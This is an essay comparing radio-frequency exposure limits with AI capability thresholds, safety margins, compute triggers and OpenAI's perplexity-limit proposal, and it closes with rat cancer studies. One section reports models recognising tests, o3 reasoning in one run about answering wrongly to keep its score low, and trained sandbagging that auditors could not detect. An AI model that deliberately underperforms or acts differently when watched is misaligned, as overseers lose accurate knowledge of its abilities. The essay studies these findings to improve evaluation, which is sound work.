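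In principle, ICNIRP could calculate its factors by combining measurements of how much people, surroundings and instruments vary, then choosing a factor large enough to protect, say, 99.9% of people. Jeschke and colleagues are not aware of an up-to-date analysis that combines all the uncertainties in this way, and ICNIRP has not claimed to have one. It describes this part of its process as "largely dependent on expert judgement". When it adopted the present factors in the 1990s, there was too little information to give them a rigorous basis across all frequencies.

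Other bodies have openly acknowledged that setting limits involves choice. In its *Board Statement* (2004), the National Radiological Protection Board (NRPB), which then advised the British government on radiation, wrote that for limits on exposure "a range of values are possible", particularly given the uncertainty about how different groups of people respond. It recommended ICNIRP's values partly because of the benefits of having the same limits in different countries, which is a good reason to agree on a number but not evidence that the number is right. ICNIRP also values stability, and in 2020 it kept its whole-body factors even though the uncertainty had fallen.

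The evidence rules out some safety factors. A factor of 2 for whole-body exposure would let workers absorb 2 W/kg, twice the level at which overheated animals change their behaviour. A factor of 1,000 would lower the limit to 0.004 W/kg, with no health benefit that ICNIRP can identify. Between those extremes, it would be hard to argue from the data that 10 is better than 8 or 12. Experts picked round numbers from a plausible range.

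AI developers that cannot calculate the right margin could reasonably do the same, by choosing a defensible one and explaining what it is supposed to cover. But ICNIRP's numbers are valuable in large part because they are the same for every manufacturer and were set before any particular phone or mast came up for approval. A margin that a company chooses for itself, and can revise while a finished model is waiting for release, has neither advantage.

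### Trained workers and vetted users

The public gets a stricter limit for two main reasons. Most people don't know when they are exposed to radio waves, so ICNIRP doesn't expect them to take precautions. They also differ more from one another than workers do, since workers are mostly healthy adults within a limited range of ages. ICNIRP says that some people, such as very young children and the elderly, may control their temperature less efficiently. This doesn't quite fit the modelling in its own guidelines, in which children needed to absorb more power than adults to warm by the same amount.

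To qualify for the higher limit under ICNIRP's 2020 definition, workers must be trained in the risks, be able to notice and respond to a hazard, and be covered by a suitable health and safety programme. ICNIRP counts them as members of the public when they are off work or when conditions are not properly controlled. Although their safety factor is smaller, ICNIRP does not consider workers to be at greater risk than anyone else if they are appropriately screened and trained.

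That may rely too much on training. Jeschke and colleagues point out that muscle and bone have no receptors that would let a worker feel deep heating. European law also requires employers to prioritise technical and organisational protections over measures that depend on the individual.

AI developers similarly distinguish between the public and trusted users. A version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in May 2025 allowed the company to give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards if other controls provided "equivalent levels of assurance". Those controls could include vetting, secure access, monitoring, logging and an incident response plan. Google may skip its usual capability assessment before a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its internal governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. It may do so even for a model that has reached a Critical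 Capability Level, but it then also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

The reasoning resembles ICNIRP's, because in each case the extra controls are supposed to make up for weaker general protection. But a radio engineer who ignores the training mostly endangers himself, whereas someone who misuses an AI model endangers other people. Expertise can therefore count against a user, because a virologist could do more with dangerous advice than a novice could. This means a company has to judge the virologist's intentions, which no training course can certify.

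ICNIRP has a rule for third parties. Its principles allow a pregnant worker to be exposed above the public limit only if the fetus stays within it. Its radio-wave guidelines are stricter and apply the public limits to the pregnant worker herself, because modelling suggests that exposing her at the worker limit could expose the fetus above the public limit. Potential victims of AI misuse are in much the same position as the fetus. This suggests that a company should first set the acceptable risk to them, then work out what access it can give vetted users.

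The number of users also matters. Suppose ten million people use a model and one in a million wants to cause a catastrophe, which makes ten attackers. If a company gives access only to 1,000 experts with the same rate of bad intentions, it should expect 0.001 attackers. Even if each expert attacker were 100 times as likely to succeed, the total risk would be 100 times lower. However, attackers would seek out expert access, and if just one got through the vetting, the risk would be ten times that from the whole public. The case for vetted access therefore depends heavily on how well vetting works against people trying to defeat it, which ICNIRP doesn't have to consider for radio engineers.

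Two of ICNIRP's rules seem worth borrowing anyway. A company could tie wider access to a controlled setting, such as a monitored laboratory account, so that the same scientist gets the ordinary safeguards at home. For research volunteers, ICNIRP recommends that an ethics committee weigh the risks of each study against the value of what it might teach. A company could similarly review a biologist's application to use a model without its usual filters for a particular experiment.

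### Early-warning levels in AI frameworks

AI developers have built margins into their frameworks, mostly to avoid discovering too late that a model has crossed a threshold. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic ran a quick preliminary check on models. It required a full set of tests if, since the last full round, effective compute had increased fourfold or six months had passed in which the company had improved the model after its initial training, for instance through further training on specific tasks or better prompting.

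Effective compute expresses an improvement in performance as the increase in computing power that would have produced it. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have if trained with four times the computing power, its effective compute is four times as high, whether the gain came from more chips or better algorithms. Anthropic used calendar time for the later improvements because it had no comparable way to measure them.

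Testers then had to judge whether the model was far enough below each capability threshold. The policy required them to leave a margin for improvements by other people, since a customer might modify the model or a thief might steal it in the months after the test. They also had to forecast informally how much better the model would do in the next round. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. If a model was only just below, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

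For automated AI research, Anthropic used an earlier marker, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. It treated a model that couldn't do these tasks as safely below the research thresholds. Once a model could, the company would start testing for the thresholds themselves, and it aimed to have stronger protection against theft in place, or nearly in place, by then.

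The fourfold trigger differs from a safety factor because ICNIRP measures down from the point of harm, whereas Anthropic measured up from the last model it had fully tested. If the threshold was at ten times that model's effective compute, a fourfold increase would still leave a margin of 2.5. If it was at only three times, the next model could cross it before a full test was due. The protection came mainly from the testers' judgement that the model was far enough below the threshold, a distance the policy did not quantify.

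For each Critical Capability Level, Google defines an alert threshold meant to warn when a model might reach that level before the next assessment. The alert can draw on test results, expert opinion and other information. When a model triggers the alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response, which will usually include stronger safeguards. If progress is fast enough to make this "safety buffer" inadequate, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold.

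This is closer to ICNIRP's method, because the warning comes at a set point below the critical level. But Google doesn't say how large the buffer is, so an outsider can't check whether it is big enough. Google can also raise the alert threshold if a model sets off the alert but Google concludes that the model's abilities are still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. That is sensible if the first setting was a poor guess, but it leaves the size of the margin to the company that would have to pay for the safeguards.

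In April 2026, Google also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below its critical levels. The one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers models whose help creates a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm. Another covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. A model at a tracked level needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, but the full safety case is mandatory only at a critical level.

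Like ICNIRP's separate limits for local heating, a tracked level marks a smaller harm that deserves attention in its own right, and is not a safety margin. The same is true of OpenAI's High level, which is below the Critical level that Astra reached in September. A company still needs a margin below each of these levels to have its safeguards ready in time.

### Why nobody can divide a test score by 10

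A safety factor needs a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so that twice the number means twice the quantity. Temperature in degrees Celsius or Fahrenheit is not on a ratio scale. ICNIRP treats 41°C as potentially harmful to tissue, and dividing that by a safety factor of 10 gives 4.1°C. But 41°C is also 105.8°F, and dividing that by 10 gives 10.6°F, or about −12°C. The result depends on the unit, and neither result is a sensible limit for living tissue. ICNIRP avoids the problem by converting the temperature into a rise above normal, and the rise into absorbed power, which is on a ratio scale, before it divides.

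Test scores have the same defect. Suppose a company decides that a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80% on a multiple-choice biology test with four options per question. A tenth of that is 8%, but a model that guesses at random would score about 25%. The company could also raise every model's score by adding easy questions, without making any model more capable. Thresholds written in words, such as "significantly help", can't be divided by ten either.

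Safety factors can be applied to computing power, time, cost and task length because these quantities can be meaningfully divided. A company can require a fourfold margin in training compute. If it is worried about tasks that take a skilled person forty hours, it can act when a model completes tasks that take four. With task length, it also has to specify how reliable the model must be, because the same model might complete ten-hour tasks half the time and one-hour tasks almost every time.

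Effective compute plays roughly the same role for test results as absorbed power does for temperature. Testers measure how performance rises with computing power, then use that relationship to convert a score into a multiple of computing power. Anthropic called the method an open research question and said the company might replace effective compute as a measure.

Even so, a ratio scale alone doesn't let AI developers work out how much safety a margin adds. ICNIRP knows this approximately, because halving the absorbed power roughly halves the rise in local temperature. No similar rule is known for compute and danger. A model with a tenth of the effective compute might be useless to an attacker or nearly as helpful as the larger one. A company can use a tenfold margin in compute to estimate how much more development it could do before reaching the threshold, which is closer to a lead time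 than to a reduction in harm.

### How large the margin has to be

A radio wave at the limit today will heat tissue by the same amount next year. AI models improve between tests, so a developer needs a margin for growth as well as for uncertainty. Its minimum size is easy to calculate. If ability on a ratio scale doubles every d months and the company tests every m months, ability grows between tests by a factor of

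2^(m/d)

When a model passes a test, it has to be below the threshold by at least the factor by which ability grows between tests. For example, if ability doubles every four months and tests come every six, the margin must be at least 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. If the threshold were completing 40-hour tasks, the company would have to act once a model could complete tasks of about 14 hours.

That assumes perfect tests and instant safeguards. Anthropic wanted to complete its tests and reach a decision within about a month. Adding that month would raise the interval to seven months and the margin to 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. If the testers might also underestimate a model's ability by a factor of two, because they failed to bring out its full ability, the margin doubles to about 6.7. Installing safeguards would lengthen the interval further.

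More recent figures make the margin larger still. Anthropic's current policy gives a ninefold improvement as its example of a normal year, which means a doubling about every 3.8 months. METR's autumn estimate put the company's pace at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Combining these figures gives only a rough idea of the sizes involved, because the ninefold figure is just an example and METR used a different measure of progress.

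| Pace compared with a normal year | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Time to grow fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 months | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| 1.3 | 2.9 months | 4.2 times | 5.8 months |
| 2 | 1.9 months | 9 times | 3.8 months |
| 3 | 1.3 months | 27 times | 2.5 months |

The margin grows exponentially with the pace, so a modest disagreement about the pace becomes a large disagreement about the margin. Across METR's range, the six-month margins run from about 4 to 27. ICNIRP's calculation has no such exponent, so if ICNIRP is wrong by a factor of two about how much people vary, the margin it needs changes by the same factor.

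When progress speeds up, a trigger based on growth in effective compute works better than a fixed testing interval. At the normal pace, a model would take over seven months to reach a fourfold increase, so Anthropic's six-month rule would usually have prompted the next test. At twice that pace, the fourfold trigger would prompt it in less than four months. The company wouldn't have to predict the speedup, as long as it kept measuring effective compute.

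Testing more often is also less burdensome than keeping a very large margin. If a company tests every month and takes another month to decide, ability would grow in that time by a factor of about 2 at twice the normal pace and 3 at three times the pace. A company that tests every six months would need margins of 9 and 27 before counting the time to decide. Margins that large might force it to put its strictest safeguards on models that are far from dangerous.

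## Measurable stand-ins for what a limit protects against

Engineers can't measure how much power every passer-by absorbs from a radio mast, so they measure the field in the air and rely on a calculation that links it to absorption. AI developers similarly can't let a model take part in a catastrophe to find out whether it could, so they judge it by its test scores, the computing power used to train it or, in a recent proposal from OpenAI, how well it predicts text.

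### Working back from the body to the air

ICNIRP derives its reference levels from computer models of the body. Researchers build these models from medical scans of adults and children, divide them into millions of small blocks and give each block the electrical properties of its tissue. They simulate radio waves arriving from different directions and calculate how much power the body absorbs. The reference level is roughly the field strength at which a body positioned to absorb the most power would reach the basic restriction, which is 0.08 W/kg for the public.

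Absorption depends strongly on frequency. A standing adult acts a little like an aerial, absorbing most efficiently when the wavelength is about twice their height, somewhere between 70 and 100 MHz. The whole-body reference level for the public is therefore strictest between 30 and 400 MHz, at 2 watts per square metre (W/m²). It rises with frequency to 10 W/m² at 2 GHz and stays there up to 300 GHz.

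Between 400 and 2,000 MHz, two formulas give the level for the public, with the frequency f in megahertz. Many phone networks use frequencies around 900 MHz, where the results are:

power density = f ÷ 200 = 900 ÷ 200 = 4.5 W/m²

electric field = 1.375 × √f = 1.375 × 30 ≈ 41 volts per metre (V/m)

Both numbers describe the same wave. In open space, power density equals the square of the electric field divided by 377, and 41.25² ÷ 377 is about 4.5. An engineer can use whichever instrument is available.

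Suppose an antenna's beam is as strong as a 1,000-watt source that radiates equally in all directions. At a distance of r metres, that power is spread over a sphere with an area of 4πr². The power density falls to the reference level of 4.5 W/m² at r = √(1,000 ÷ (4π × 4.5)), or about 4.2 metres, so the operator has to keep the public out of the beam up to that distance. At 50 metres the exposure is about 0.03 W/m², less than 1% of the reference level.

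A rough calculation shows how cautious the reference level is for an adult. A 70 kg adult facing the antenna presents about 0.7 square metres to the wave. Even if the body absorbed everything that hit it, it would take in 4.5 × 0.7 = 3.15 watts, or 0.045 W/kg, a little over half the basic restriction. An 18 kg child presents perhaps 0.25 square metres and could absorb up to about 0.06 W/kg, because small bodies have more surface area per kilogram. The reference level has to protect the child, so it is stricter than an adult needs.

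### Where the field is a poor guide

Very close to an antenna, the electric and magnetic fields have not yet formed a regular wave. Energy moves back and forth between the antenna and the space around it, and a nearby body changes how the antenna behaves. Engineers call this region the reactive near field. It extends about a sixth of a wavelength from the antenna, or roughly 5 cm at 900 MHz and 2.4 cm at 2 GHz.

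A reading taken there is a much poorer indicator of absorption. Up to 2 GHz, ICNIRP still lets engineers use the reference levels, but they must check the electric and magnetic fields separately. Above 2 GHz, they may not use the reference levels in this region and must assess the basic restriction itself.

The reference levels can also fail far from an antenna. At 10 W/m², the 18 kg child would intercept about 2.5 watts, or 0.14 W/kg. The body reflects part of this, but ICNIRP acknowledges that small children exposed at the reference level could exceed the whole-body basic restriction by about 40% in the worst case, mainly between 1 and 4 GHz. Jeschke and colleagues found the same problem for a small, light worker.

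ICNIRP kept the reference levels anyway, because it judged the excess too small to affect health. A child 40% over the limit would absorb 0.112 W/kg, about 1/36 of 4 W/kg. ICNIRP could make that judgement because it knew the size of both the error and the safety margin.

### How laboratories test phones

Phones transmit within millimetres of the body, so laboratories test them against the basic restriction, using a substitute for the person. The usual substitute is a plastic shell in the shape of a large man's head, filled with a liquid that has the electrical properties of tissue. A technician fixes the phone against the cheek and sets it to transmit at full power, and a robot moves a small probe through the liquid to measure the electric field. The absorbed power follows from

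SAR = σE² ÷ ρ

where σ is the liquid's electrical conductivity, E the field inside it and ρ its density. At 900 MHz, the standard liquid has a conductivity of about 0.97 siemens per metre and a density of about 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre. A field of about 45 V/m in the liquid therefore corresponds to 2 W/kg.

In the United States, tissue may absorb no more than 1.6 W/kg from a phone, averaged over any 1 gram. ICNIRP's limit for the head and torso, which Europe uses, is 2 W/kg averaged over 10 grams. The American limit is stricter by more than the difference between 1.6 and 2, because averaging over more tissue can mask a small hot spot. Suppose one gram absorbs 4 W/kg and the nine grams around it absorb 1 W/kg each. The ten-gram average is (4 + 9) ÷ 10 = 1.3 W/kg, so the phone passes in Europe, but it fails in the United States because one gram absorbs 4 W/kg. ICNIRP averages over 10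 grams because heat spreads through tissue, which makes the larger average a better guide to the rise in temperature.

The result also depends heavily on the gap between the phone and the model body, because absorption falls steeply over the first few millimetres. For years, manufacturers could run the torso test with a gap of 15 mm or more, on the assumption that people carried their phones in a holster. When ANFR, the French agency that manages radio frequencies, tested 95 phones in 2015 with no gap, 89% of them exceeded 2 W/kg. Europe has since cut the permitted gap for the torso to 5 mm, so phones had to emit less to pass the test even though the limit didn't change.

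In September 2023, ANFR ordered Apple to stop selling the iPhone 12 in France. The phone had passed the torso test at a distance of 5 mm, but it reached 5.74 W/kg in the limb test, where the limit is 4 W/kg. The limb test simulates a phone in the hand or in a trouser pocket, with no gap. The result was 44% over the limit but only about a seventh of the 40 W/kg that ICNIRP uses as its threshold for limbs. Apple changed the software for French users, ANFR measured 3.94 W/kg, and sales resumed.

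Apple said the iPhone 12 used slightly more power when it detected that it was resting on a surface such as a table. The French test did not account for this feature, so if Apple was right, the laboratory measured the phone at the power it used when nobody was holding it, and the result overstated exposure in normal use. ANFR did not have to determine whether anyone had received 5.74 W/kg, because a manufacturer has to pass the test as it stands.

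### Computing power as a legal trigger

The easiest thing to measure about an AI model is how much computing went into training it. Developers can estimate this before training starts. European Union regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results).

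By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the European threshold.

The European compute threshold resembles a reference level in that exceeding it prompts closer inspection but doesn't settle the matter. A developer over the threshold can still argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. But a model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations may still be dangerous, whereas a mast below the reference level has complied with the limit. The European Commission can therefore classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other evidence.

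V3, a model released by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in December 2024, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on many benchmarks with about a third of the compute needed to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, a developer could match today's 10²⁵-operation model two years later with 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. A fixed compute threshold would then miss a growing number of capable models.

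Compute thresholds can also catch harmless models, since a wasteful developer may use 10²⁵ operations to train a mediocre one. That mistake mostly creates unnecessary paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is worse, and it becomes more likely as training gets more efficient.

### When tests make a model look weaker than it is

Reference levels usually overstate how much people absorb, because ICNIRP derives them for the worst case. Capability evaluations have no built-in tendency to overstate what a model can do. A success is good evidence that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the testers wrote poor instructions, gave the model too little time or left out a useful tool. Attackers can keep trying for months after the testers have stopped.

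Some evaluations err on the side of caution. A written test can overstate how much a model helps in a real laboratory, because answering questions leaves out the handwork. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) gave virologists and AI models questions about practical laboratory work. The virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. But in the trial by Hong and colleagues, which ran that summer, novices with AI were no more likely than those with only the internet to complete the core sequence of tasks.

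A developer could choose tests that are easier than the dangerous task and treat a model as safe only if it fails them. Anthropic's earlier marker for automated research, based on software tasks of two to eight hours, worked this way. But such tests stop being useful once models pass them, and the strongest models now pass many. The developer then has to use harder tests, where a failure is more difficult to interpret.

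A second source of error, which has no equivalent in radio waves, is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to rate how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

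A model that recognises a test might still do its best, so recognition alone doesn't make the result wrong. But in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) gave o3 a chemistry test along with a document stating that a model that did too well would not be deployed, and in one run o3 reasoned that it should answer some questions wrongly to keep its score below 50%. The researchers had designed the situation to tempt it, so the case shows that a model can deliberately underperform, but not how often this happens in ordinary evaluations.

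Testers also have trouble catching a model that underperforms on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues report that one team trained some models to do this and another team could not reliably identify them. Better prompts did not consistently restore the hidden ability, but further training did, even with a single correct example of the task. The same training sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

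That last problem matters less for setting a threshold than it did in the exercise, because a company needs to know how capable an attacker could make the model, whatever the reason for its first poor score. The company could train every model on a few examples of each dangerous task and use the higher of the scores from before and after training. This is the closest AI equivalent of testing a phone at full power, although further training costs more than changing a setting, and nobody can be sure it has brought out all of the model's abilities.

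Testers can also refuse to draw a conclusion, as engineers do when they are too close to an antenna. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. The model often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further work. Apollo was testing the model's behaviour more than its abilities, but the same rule would make sense for capability tests. If a model shows signs of recognising a test, the company should treat a low score as missing evidence and leave open whether the model has crossed the threshold. ICNIRP can tell engineers in advance where its reference levels stop working, because the boundary depends on the wavelength, but testers might get no such warning if a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

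### OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI exceeds people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may become relative to humans. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. For the first limit, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

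According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Most capability thresholds start from a particular attack or accident, but this danger depends on the size of the gap between the model and the people overseeing it. OpenAI therefore needs a general measure of ability.

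It suggests using perplexity, which it calls the "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of text, so the quality of its predictions is what to track.

A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next, and perplexity is another way of writing the same number:

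loss = −(1 ÷ N) × sum of ln p(actual token), over N tokens

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI published its own scores for the first time. Lower scores are better. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the company's latest models score below 0.8. These scores must be losses, since perplexity can never be below 1. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens, the typical probability that its models gave to the correct token rose from e^−0.99, about 37%, to more than e^−0.8, about 45%.

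Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because a company that finds a more efficient algorithm gets a better score, which moves it closer to the limit. A METR researcher makes this point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), where Mowshowitz also welcomes the measure. A perplexity limit would have applied to a model like DeepSeek's V3 if it predicted text as well as larger models did.

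Comparing losses between companies is harder because their software can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose a model's negative logarithms for a passage add up to 20. If its software divides the passage into 25 tokens, the loss is 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8. If another system divides it into 20, an equally good prediction gives a loss of 1. Companies could avoid this by averaging over characters instead, but they would also have to use the same text, and no model could have seen it in training. Faisal notes that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. Phone laboratories solved the equivalent problem by agreeing on one plastic head and one recipe for the liquid.

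### What perplexity misses

The larger problem is that OpenAI's measure covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of the recent improvement in reasoning and coding. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that on OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scores little better than GPT-4, which is almost three years older. Anyone who had relied on perplexity during those years would have concluded that OpenAI's models had barely improved.

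Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but said it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, gives his comparison of loss with Anthropic's overall capability score. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss.

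| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss compared with GPT-4o | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss gets worse while its abilities stay the same. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) raise the same objection in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably do very badly at predicting text that contains one. They still think a temporary limit on perplexity would be better than nothing, though worse than other ways to slow AI development.

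His third objection is that if companies could not improve pretraining under the limit, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and according to 凤凰网科技, the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A reference level doesn't create this incentive, because an operator who lowers the field to comply also lowers the absorption. An AI company, however, could comply with a limit on perplexity by shifting to a riskier method.

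### A limit without a number

OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal also doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because publishing the scores gives other companies something to compare with and was commercially costly for OpenAI. But no company has to change anything until somebody sets a number.

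OpenAI would have trouble deriving a reference level. ICNIRP calculates one only after it has set the basic restriction. OpenAI has proposed the equivalent of a reference level before anyone has settled on a basic restriction, and it lacks the calculation that would connect the two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, wrote in a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity.

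Pachocki concedes some of this. Larsen and colleagues list four challenges that he names himself, including that the measure is detached from evaluations people can act on and that its floor is unknown. Text is never fully predictable, so loss cannot fall to zero, but nobody knows how low it can go. A model that improves from 0.8 to 0.75 has covered half the remaining distance if the floor is 0.7, but only a sixth if it is 0.5. Unless the floor is known, a safety factor applied to loss would have no clear meaning.

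Monitoring might link a model's loss to the harm a limit is meant to prevent. Companies could measure how reliably people detect misbehaviour in models with progressively lower loss, find where detection starts to fail, and set the limit some way before that point. As ICNIRP does, they would test the worst case, here the most capable model anyone can make from a given pretrained model. A company whose pretrained model is as good as GPT-4o's would then have to assume that the model could be made at least as capable as o3.

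This worst case is less secure than ICNIRP's. A body cannot absorb more power than the wave delivers, which limits how wrong a reference level can be. There is no known comparable limit on what reinforcement learning can add to a pretrained model, so a model that seemed safe under this year's methods could become dangerous under next year's even if its loss stays the same.

Kaplan would therefore combine loss with other measures. According to 凤凰网科技, he also wants companies to track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. A radio operator can safely meet either the reference level or the basic restriction, but AI companies could not safely choose among Kaplan's measures, since an advance could show up on one but not another. It would be safer to require extra safeguards as soon as a model crossed the limit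 on any one of them.

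## Disputed evidence on radio waves and cancer

ICNIRP sets limits only against harms that it considers substantiated. Scientists have argued for decades about whether cancer should be one of them.

### ICNIRP's test for evidence

ICNIRP requires evidence of harm to be independently verified, of sufficient quality and consistent with current understanding, so that it bases limits on "genuine effects, rather than unsupported claims". It may relax these requirements when scientists know enough, for example about the mechanism, to confirm that harm can reasonably be expected. Heating is well understood, so ICNIRP could limit a new kind of transmitter before several teams had shown that it burns people.

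The test leaves a lot to judgement, because ICNIRP doesn't specify how many teams must find an effect, or what follows when one team finds it and another doesn't. ICNIRP considers reports of harm even when nobody knows the mechanism, but such reports may be hard to reconcile with current understanding. Cancer is an example, because a radio-wave photon has too little energy to break DNA directly. The case for a cancer risk therefore depends mainly on animal experiments and on studies of people who use phones.

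### Tumours in male rats

In 1999, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the National Toxicology Program (NTP), a government testing programme, to study long-term exposure to radio waves. According to *U.S. policy on wireless technologies and public health protection*, the FDA was concerned that existing limits protected only against short-term heating. The project cost more than $30 million, and the NTP published its final reports in 2018.

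The researchers exposed rats to phone signals for about 18 hours a day, alternating ten minutes on and ten minutes off, for up to two years. Different groups absorbed 1.5, 3 or 6 W/kg over the whole body. Half the exposed groups received a type of signal called GSM and half a type called CDMA, and both were compared with the same unexposed group. The clearest results came from males exposed to CDMA:

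| Absorbed power | Male rats | Malignant heart schwannomas | Malignant brain gliomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 W/kg | 90 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 W/kg | 90 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 W/kg | 90 | 6 | 3 |

Schwannomas grow from the cells that insulate nerves, and gliomas from supporting cells in the brain. At 6 W/kg, GSM also produced five heart schwannomas in 90 male rats. *Scientific evidence invalidates health assumptions underlying the FCC and ICNIRP exposure limit* (Belyaev, Blackman and colleagues, 2022) reports that an outside panel judged there was "clear evidence" of cancer for the heart tumours and "some evidence" for the brain tumours. The researchers who ran the experiment found no significant increase in either tumour in female rats or in mice.

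With so few tumours, one more could change the conclusion. If six tumours were scattered at random over the 180 male rats in the unexposed and highest-exposure CDMA groups, all six would land in the exposed group about 1.4% of the time. With a seventh tumour among the controls, the chance of at least six landing in the exposed group would be about 6%, which most scientists would not call significant.

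However, unexposed males of this strain rarely develop heart schwannomas. *Methodologically solid and analytically rigorous* (Mevissen, Ducray and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual rate at 0.8%. At that rate, a group of 90 would have no tumours about half the time, so the absence of tumours in the control group is not surprising. Six or more tumours would occur in only about one group in 10,000, or about one in 850 at the 1.3% rate given in *Controversy in Electromagnetic Safety*. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for this particular result.

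But the Australian Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety Agency (ARPANSA) counts 12,800 statistical tests in the NTP study and argues, in *Study on experimental animals and cancer* (2025), that many hundreds would be significant by chance alone. A 5% false-alarm rate would give 640. The real number is probably lower, because a test on a very rare tumour often can't reach significance, but the NTP would still have found some spurious increases.

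The exposed male rats also lived longer than the unexposed ones, which complicates the comparison. Only 28% of the unexposed males survived to the end of the study, compared with at least half in every exposed group. Both tumours tend to appear late in life, so the exposed rats had more time to develop them. The NTP corrected for survival in its statistics, but no correction can show what the rats that died early would have developed.

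Researchers also disagree about whether the highest dose overheated the animals. A pilot study found that body temperature rose by no more than 1°C. ARPANSA's *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026) argues that the pilot probably missed part of the rise, because it measured temperature under the skin and only after exposure ended. If the rats did overheat, the heat could have caused the tumours, and the limits are already set to prevent overheating.

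The NTP's lowest exposure was about 19 times ICNIRP's whole-body limit for the public, and its highest was 75 times. Toxicologists use high doses because a few hundred rats are too few to reveal a small increase in a rare tumour, but they then have to work out what the result means at ordinary doses.

A study by the Ramazzini Institute in Italy, also published in 2018, tested exposures much closer to everyday levels. It used 2,448 rats and exposed some of them to a 1.8 GHz signal like that of a phone mast for 19 hours a day, from before birth until they died naturally. At the highest field strength, 50 V/m, the animals absorbed about 0.1 W/kg, slightly above the public limit of 0.08 W/kg and well below the worker limit of 0.4 W/kg. Three of the 207 males in that group developed malignant heart schwannomas, compared with none of the 412 unexposed males. If three tumours were distributed at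 random among those 619 rats, all three would fall in the exposed group about 4% of the time.

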